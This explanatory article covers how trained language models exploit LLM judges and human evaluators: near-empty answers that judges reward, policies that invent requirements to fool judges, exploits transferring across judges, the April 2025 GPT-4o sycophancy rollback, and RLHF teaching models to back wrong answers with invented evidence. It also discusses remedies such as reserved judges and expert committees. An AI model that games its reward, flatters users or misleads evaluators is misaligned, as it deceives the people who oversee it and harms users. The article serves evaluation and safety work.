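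The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The judge was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). The trick worked less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%, still slightly above Qwen3-32B.

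A variant of the experiment removed most of that weakness. Liu and colleagues trained Llama with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, and the resulting policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Among other tricks, the policy invented requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

### When the exploit did not transfer

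The researchers trained two more reasoning judges without distillation, rewarding them only for scores close to the reference judge's. Policies trained with either judge fooled that judge but not the reference judge. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' reference score late in training |
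|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't predict whether an exploit will transfer. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the distilled 8B judge did, but the policies trained with it fooled only the 14B judge.

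The results also depended on the judge's size, the length of its reasoning, and the base policy. With a distilled 1.7B judge, the reference score eventually fell, though less than with a score-only judge of that size. Distilled judges that wrote about 40 or 200 tokens of reasoning led to lower reference scores on average than the judge that wrote about 980. The two Qwen policies did not match the Llama policy's success, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to differences between the base models.

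A simple example may explain why distillation has this effect. Suppose ten tricks fool the training judge, and one of them also fools the strong judge. If the policy is equally likely to find any of the ten first, the strong judge has a 90% chance of catching that first trick. Now suppose distillation removes eight of the errors that only the training judge made. Only two tricks fool the new training judge, but one of them also fools the strong judge, so the strong judge's chance of catching the first trick drops to 50% even though the training judge has improved.

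The experiment can't establish how widely such exploits transfer, because OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, and a judge from another company might have rejected the outputs. But the result does show that a developer shouldn't take parallel score curves as proof that both judges' biases stayed the same. Suppose the training judge's score rises from 60 to 85 and the strong judge's from 50 to 75. Quality may have improved by 25 points, or it may be unchanged while both judges' biases grew by 25 points. If the curves diverge, at least one judge's bias has changed.

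### Transfer between model families

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested transfer across companies on problems with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four solutions to each problem in a set of grade-school maths problems and judged them itself, without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it with DPO to favour the solutions it had accepted. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study.

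The model's acceptance of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other families, which had no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
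| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the least transfer to the panel. Over three runs, the panel unanimously accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. Shared errors were only part of the problem, because even if the three judges had erred independently at the rates in the table, they would have unanimously accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers. A committee is a poor check when each judge accepts most wrong answers, even if the judges' errors are unrelated.

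Training against the whole panel made the problem worse. Zhou rewarded the policy only when all three judges accepted an answer, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the Qwen3 14B judge, which had no role in this reward, rose from 56% to 85%. This judge belongs to the same family as the policy and one of the panel members, so its result is weaker evidence of transfer than the Llama and Gemma results.

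When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, exploitation occurred in only three of five runs, where acceptance rose but accuracy didn't. A Qwen judge then graded the answers from two of those runs and one unaffected run. It accepted more wrong answers from the two affected runs (62% and 64%, compared with 35% before training), but not from the unaffected one.

Exploitation is also a greater danger on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, because the judge has more wrong answers to accept. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most 80 points when that accuracy is 20%, and by at most 16 when it is 84%. Zhou measured a gap of about 74 points when the model answered without reasoning, and about 9 when it reasoned first. All these judges were small open models, however, and the study doesn't show how often such answers would fool a frontier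 model.

### Answers with almost no content

Some exploits are cruder than a convincing wrong solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one they noticed when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun writing answers of fewer than 30 tokens that contained no solution, and the judge still rewarded them. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it.

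In a test of several judges with ten near-empty answers on five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted an average of 15% of the answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 67%, compared with 13% for the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, so choosing the larger Qwen model would have been a mistake here. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's acceptance rate to 51% but raised the 7B model's to 40%.

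To fix this, the researchers generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7B judge fine-tuned on the combined set accepted 0.1% of the near-empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone accepted 1.1% on average. However, that judge still accepted 11.5% in the worst case.

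Newer judges may need the repair less. Lyu and colleagues tried several empty answers on 471 problems, and Qwen3.8 27B accepted each one on at most 1.5% of them. But this kind of repair protects only against faults that resemble the added examples, so it does little against a full-length solution that contains a mistake.

### Consulting the strong judge during training

Reward models make errors on unfamiliar answers, so a developer may want to use the strong judge during training. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this without calling the judge on every pair of answers. The reward model compares two answers and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. If the distance is below a threshold, the reward model's verdict is used. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judges the pair.

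This works better than sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random, as the results on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, show:

| Share of pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The benefit to the trained policy was smaller. Llama 3.1 8B won 24.5% of comparisons on an earlier version of Arena-Hard before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. It won 29.8% when R1 decided 18% of pairs during training, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs went to R1. The average score on MT-Bench, another benchmark, hardly changed.

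The price is that R1 can no longer serve as an independent check, even though it decides fewer than a fifth of the pairs. In this method, the policy writes four answers to each prompt, and an answer's reward depends on its average lead over the other three:

reward of answer i = (lead over j + lead over k + lead over l) / 3.

Four answers make six pairs. If R1 judges one pair, its choice affects the rewards of two of the four answers. Xu and colleagues also treat R1's choice of a winner as nearly certain, so it can count for more than a low-confidence prediction from the reward model.

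R1 also judges the pairs that matter most for a later check. When the policy drifts toward new kinds of answers, the reward model becomes uncertain and more of them go to R1. An answer that fools R1 earns a reward, and the policy learns to write more like it. If the developer later uses R1 to compare checkpoints, it will probably overrate those answers.

The arrangement may still be worthwhile, because the strong judge does more good by preventing errors than by finding them afterwards. But the developer then needs a different judge to choose between checkpoints. That judge should also examine pairs on which the reward model was confident, because a bias already present in the preference data, such as a preference for longer responses, won't necessarily make the reward model uncertain.

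### Choosing again and again with one judge

A judge can lose its independence even if its scores are never used as a reward. Suppose a developer tries eight variants of a training recipe, keeps the one the judge scores highest, and makes eight new variants of the winner. The variants are all equally good, but the judge's bias toward their style is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of eight such values averages 1.42 points above the mean. If each round's bias carries over to the next, the judge's score rises by about 14 points in ten rounds with no improvement in quality, and using new prompts would not remove this bias.

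Even a single round of selection can greatly widen the gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the share of programs that pass the tests. Zhou had a 1.7B model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then act as the judge to choose among them. When the model judged one program per problem, its acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate. When it picked the program it rated best out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

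*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports the same problem in a system that repeatedly revises an agent and keeps the changes that its judge scores higher. Some changes raised the scores by matching the judge's preferred wording, without adding anything of substance. The developers had also tuned the judge, whose verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. Trusted labels, like judges, become less reliable as a check when developers optimize against them, so a developer who adjusts a judge's instructions should test the result on labels that did not influence the adjustments.

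### Remedies and their limits

Reading the answers is the easiest remedy, and it exposed the Llama policy that two strong judges had rated highly. A small sample is enough to find common faults. If 5% of answers have an obvious fault, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The developer should also read some of the highest-scoring answers and some from just before and after any sudden rise in the score, since Liu and colleagues saw such a rise.

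But a quick reading won't catch every error. In one of Wang's runs, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge accepted the solution, and a hurried reader might too. Someone has to check the work, which takes time and, in fields such as medicine, the right training.

A second remedy is to reserve one judge for the end. It should come from a different family than the training judge and should not have supplied any training labels, rewards or earlier choices. The developer uses it once, to compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model. If the checkpoint loses, something is probably wrong, but a win is weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 met the same conditions in Liu's experiment and the trained model still fooled it.

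The reserved judge also has to be kept out of checkpoint selection, because each submission is another chance for a bad checkpoint to fool it. If five bad checkpoints each have an independent 20% chance of fooling the judge, a developer who submits them one after another until one passes has a 67% chance of getting one approved.

A developer can check the judge without relying on another judge's opinion by setting aside tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests. The judge grades the policy's answers without seeing the solutions or tests, and at each checkpoint the developer compares the share the judge accepts with the share that are correct. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted 94% of answers when only 20% were right.

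Automatic checks also make mistakes, especially when the format of the policy's answers changes. Wang examined 300 answers from runs where the format had drifted, all of which a judge had accepted and the answer checker had marked wrong. The checker had misread 5.7% of them. A bigger limitation is that a policy could solve maths problems honestly and still exploit the judge on essays.

Checkable tasks also allow a better judging method, in which the judge must commit to its own answer before using the policy's. If it accepts only matching answers, it can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems the policy got wrong can therefore accept at most 7% of those wrong answers. When Zhou only told the 4B Qwen judge to recompute the solution, it accepted 72% of wrong answers, but when the judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%.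 The judge must be able to solve the task. On the coding problems, the method reduced the excess acceptance of an 8B judge from 38 to 23 points but increased that of the 1.7B judge from 59 to 64.

For open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on adversarial examples, updating their instructions and combining several judges. But their attempts to rewrite the reference judge's instructions failed, and Zhou's panel results give reason for caution about combining judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that having models argue against each other during training helps keep the judge robust. Even if these methods make exploitation rarer, a developer with no answer key still needs qualified people to determine whether the answers have improved.

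## Human experts as the final check

Expert testers sometimes notice a fault that every automatic score misses, but their reports can prevent a bad release only if the developer acts on them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though some of its testers had doubts about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

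The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals of different weights. It combined a number of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter post on the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

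OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Internal experts also spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the pre-launch evaluations measured it.

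A complaint about tone is easy to dismiss as a matter of taste. If a tester had said that the model agreed with users too readily, OpenAI could have measured this, for example by having people confidently state false beliefs and counting how often the model agreed. The A/B tests couldn't replace such a measurement because they rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just begun to reward.

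OpenAI launched an update that had good metrics despite a few testers' negative impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By the weekend users were complaining about the model's excessive praise, as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) describes. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

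The programmer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel that something is off about an update that turns out to be fine. If they usually do, a vague complaint is weak evidence of a problem.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays New York Times reporting, gives a conflicting account in which an internal team warned of sycophancy in a planned update. Management reportedly overrode the team because engagement metrics took priority. If this was the April update, someone did identify the sycophancy. Both accounts could still be true, because OpenAI's statement covers only its hands-on testing.

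### What became of the new rules

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even if the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of each update.

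Sycophancy has since declined. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, based on a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. Among independent researchers, a team from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

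OpenAI has also disclosed at least one unwelcome result. In October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI said in its safety report that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of its measures. The model's HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. OpenAI released the update anyway and showed the error rates only in a chart, without exact figures.

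Reward signals continued to have effects that OpenAI noticed late. Shrivastava's *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors* describes a reward for playful language that OpenAI had meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and they spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. The fault was harmless and easy to see, yet it lasted through several versions. None of these accounts mentions OpenAI stopping a launch because its testers disliked the model's behaviour, so they provide no evidence that this part of the new rules works.

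### Blind comparisons on well-chosen prompts

An expert committee is a more formal version of OpenAI's hands-on testing. Several qualified people judge the same answers under rules that the developer writes beforehand. Their time is expensive, so they come last, after staged selection has reduced the candidates to two or three. The version already in use should be among the candidates, because the committee also has to decide whether to release anything new.

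The experts shouldn't know which version wrote which answer, and the order of the answers should be random. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabelled pieces of work by language models and by people. The researchers removed model names from the files, but style could still reveal the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Two checkpoints from one run are harder to tell apart, but an expert who knows that training makes answers longer could guess which came later.

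Many of the prompts should be ones where the training judge and the strong judge prefer different versions, because at least one judge is wrong in each of those cases. The committee also needs a random sample of the other prompts to catch errors the judges share. The two groups of prompts need separate weights in the result.

Suppose the judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 prompts. The experts compare the versions on 100 of these and on 100 random prompts from the remaining 800. They prefer the new version on 40 of the first hundred and 55 of the second. A simple total gives it 95 wins out of 200, or 47.5%. But the disagreements make up only a fifth of all prompts, so the correct estimate is

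0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 55% = 52%.

### Separate verdicts and written reasons

Each expert should reach a verdict before seeing anyone else's, including a judge's. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had graded at business schools wrote their own rubrics and marked the model's answers before seeing the automatic rubric and grade. They often gave the same answer different amounts of partial credit. Seeing the automatic grade first might have hidden this disagreement.

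Experts are more easily swayed outside their own specialty. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examined this with a small set of questions on which experts and a model disagreed about an answer's relevance. After reading the model's reasoning, experts in a nearby field adopted the model's judgment more often than experts on the exact topic did. A cardiologist may therefore not be a good judge of answers about skin disease.

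Experts should be able to abstain when they lack the knowledge to mark an answer. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) gave physicians and language-model judges this option in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine language-model judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers.

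When experts write down the reasons for their preferences, the developer can see what to fix, which a win rate alone doesn't show. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped their experts' reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting.

People can give reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and the participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A reason is more useful if it points to a particular passage that someone else can check. For example, "The second paragraph tells the user to stop taking the medicine" is better evidence than "the tone is off".

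The developer should then report how often the experts agreed before any discussion. Raw agreement can mislead when nearly all answers get the same verdict, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two experts each pass half the answers, they agree on 50% by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If they each pass 90% of the answers, chance agreement is 82%, and the same 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers who use human graders to publish an agreement statistic such as kappa.

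### Deciding in advance what blocks a release

OpenAI had no fixed threshold at which its testers' doubts would stop the update. Without one, managers have to weigh objections against a launch date when they already know which outcome they want.

The threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose five experts examine a new version independently. Each has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fault, a 60% chance of noticing a more obvious one, and a 10% chance of objecting to a version that is fine.

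| Objections needed to block | Subtle fault blocked | Obvious fault blocked | Sound version blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83% | 99% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 91% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 68% | 1% |

A majority vote, the usual way to combine experts' verdicts, would miss most subtle faults, but giving each expert a veto would block two in five good releases.

Developers can handle experts' objections with a two-step rule. One objection requires the developer to run a targeted test before launch, and two independent reports of the same fault block the release until the developer fixes it. For dangerous faults, such as a wrong drug dose, one confirmed example could be enough to block the release. Under this rule, the complaints about GPT-4o's tone would have led to more testing, even though nobody had yet identified the cause.

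### How far experts agree with each other and with judges

Experts often disagree, especially when the scale is fine or the question is a matter of judgment. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), two physicians who independently graded 80 diagnoses agreed on 91% when the only options were right and wrong, but on 71% when there were five grades. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated summaries of health data. The reliability of their average rating, where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 for relevance but only 0.42 for harm, which probably matters more for a release decision.

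In the largest comparison, *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese physicians, 135 people in all, marked the same 82,500 rubric criteria as met or unmet. Their agreement averaged 0.77 on macro-F1, the measure HealthBench also uses, but ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model had written the answers. Agreement was lowest for models that more often gave plausible answers without spelling out details such as when to seek emergency care. A policy that learns to write vaguer answers could therefore also make the experts less consistent.

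*sudo L7* (2026) made a similar comparison with software engineers, who graded attempts at coding tasks. The table shows how closely experts agreed with each other and with automatic graders. The studies use different measures, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Measure | Between experts | Automatic grader and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, professional work | Agreement | 71% | 66% |
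| *sudo L7*, coding criteria | Agreement | 85% | 85% to 86% |
| *MedEvoEval*, diagnoses | Agreement | 91% | 86% and 90% |
| Philipp and colleagues, medical answers | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.69 (best judge) |
| Zheng and colleagues, medical criteria | Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

When checking whether an answer is correct or meets a stated criterion, a good judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does. In Zheng and colleagues' study, one judge, a small Qwen model trained on physicians' verdicts, agreed with both physician groups more than the groups agreed with each other.

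A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other, because a comparison between two experts includes the mistakes of both. Suppose two experts are each right on 85% of answers and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 85% of the time. A judge that matches the agreement rate between experts isn't necessarily as accurate as they are, and its errors may all favour the same version.

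Some of the agreement in *sudo L7* may also be artificial, because where the model graders were unanimous, the engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it. Graders that were equally good at checking criteria differed in judging which of two attempts at a task was better. Out of 15 pairs, Gemini 4 Argon made the same choice as the reference engineer on 14, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. Fifteen pairs are too few for a firm ranking of the graders, but a developer choosing between versions needs this kind of judgment.

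### Where judges and professionals part ways

Language-model judges match experts less well when quality has no agreed criteria. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 comparisons between ideas from 16 language models for 100 brands, with the models' names hidden and the order random. Three language-model judges then compared the same pairs, in both orders and under three sets of instructions.

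The rank correlation between the judges' and the professionals' orderings of the models ranged from 0.04, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on short consumer insights, to 0.63, for Claude 4 Sonnet on deliberately unconventional ideas. Changing a judge's instructions could change its correlation considerably. GPT-4o's correlation on insights was 0.17 with one set of instructions and 0.52 with another. Bhat and colleagues at the company Springboards.ai conclude that such judges should not select or rank models for this work.

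The judges' errors may not fully explain why their rankings differed from the professionals'. The professionals had only slight preferences. The most popular model would beat the least popular in just 61% of comparisons, and most pairwise win rates lay between 45% and 55%. Each model took part in about 1,400 comparisons, or roughly 460 for each of the three kinds of idea, and a win rate based on 460 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Chance therefore affected the professionals' ranking, and even a perfect judge would not have matched it exactly.

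The result also depended on the professionals' country. Those in the United States preferred OpenAI's o3, while those in Australia and Britain preferred DeepSeek Chat. A committee for a product used in many countries should therefore include professionals from more than one.

### Experts and crowd workers

Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, cost far less than experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much the choice between them matters, using a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The two experts on a given pair disagreed with each other about half the time.

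The experts and the crowd nevertheless ranked the six models in the dataset the same way. Differences on single answers mostly cancel out in an average, but Jha argues that luck also helped. Switching from experts to the crowd typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the switch would change the ranking 86% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints are often that close, so choosing experts or the crowd could decide which one ranks higher.

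Jha tested three open language models of moderate size as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. The cause is unknown. If stronger judges show the same pattern, an expert committee would add something that neither a judge nor a crowd provides.

Crowd workers can miss flattery, which was the fault in OpenAI's update. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowd workers read conversations in which one person supports another. Where the experts typically found a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker read it as validating or understanding in 48% of conversations. No two experts disagreed in that way. It takes training to tell real support from a show of it, and to recognize an answer that only flatters.

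Experts may be less useful for other tasks. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) compared experts with crowd workers on 30 pairs of answers written from search results. The experts agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did, but neither group produced a reliable vote.

### When training misleads the people who check

Human approval can become a bad measure in the same way a reward score can. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write simple tests. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on the same task and the other on Chatbot Arena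 votes.

Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students were hired to judge policies' answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely improved the policies, but the evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterward.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
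|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so the readers in the first row did worse than a coin flip. The trained policy had learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence and consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones now often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

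These were small models by today's standards, and the evaluators worked quickly. The answer key for the reading questions came from people without a time limit, so the task was within human ability. But later work found similar problems. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but on one benchmark it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, all of which a policy can easily increase.

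Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers can be fooled like anyone else. An expert committee is safer if its members have time to look up the sources and run the programs. The developer can also mix in answers from both the old and new versions that are known to be wrong. If the experts approve more of the new version's wrong answers, some of its lead probably comes from being more persuasive.

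### Faults too rare for a small panel

Careful checking takes time, which limits how much a committee can read. Each comparison in GDPval took more than an hour. At that pace, three experts judging 200 pairs each would need over 600 hours, which would cost more than $60,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

Experts who read so few answers will often miss a rare fault. If 1% of answers contain the fault, the chance that a random sample of 100 doesn't include it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If experts recognize the fault only half the time, the chance that they miss it rises to 61%. Experts who always recognize it would still miss it 5% of the time in a sample of 300. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading 100 outputs was enough to expose the policy's trick because the trick was common.

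A fault in 1% of answers affects many people when a product is popular. In April 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each of them had received one answer, a 1% fault rate would have given 5 million people a faulty one.

Some faults appear only over several messages. A model may, for example, give in to a user only after the tenth message. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The committee should therefore read some long conversations too, although each one takes time away from other checks.

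A strong judge can help experts find faulty answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain a fault, and the judge flags 300 answers, including 60 of the faulty ones. Experts who read those 300 will see 60 faulty answers, while a random 300 would contain about three. They still need a random sample, because the 40 faulty answers the judge didn't flag may be of a kind it consistently misses.
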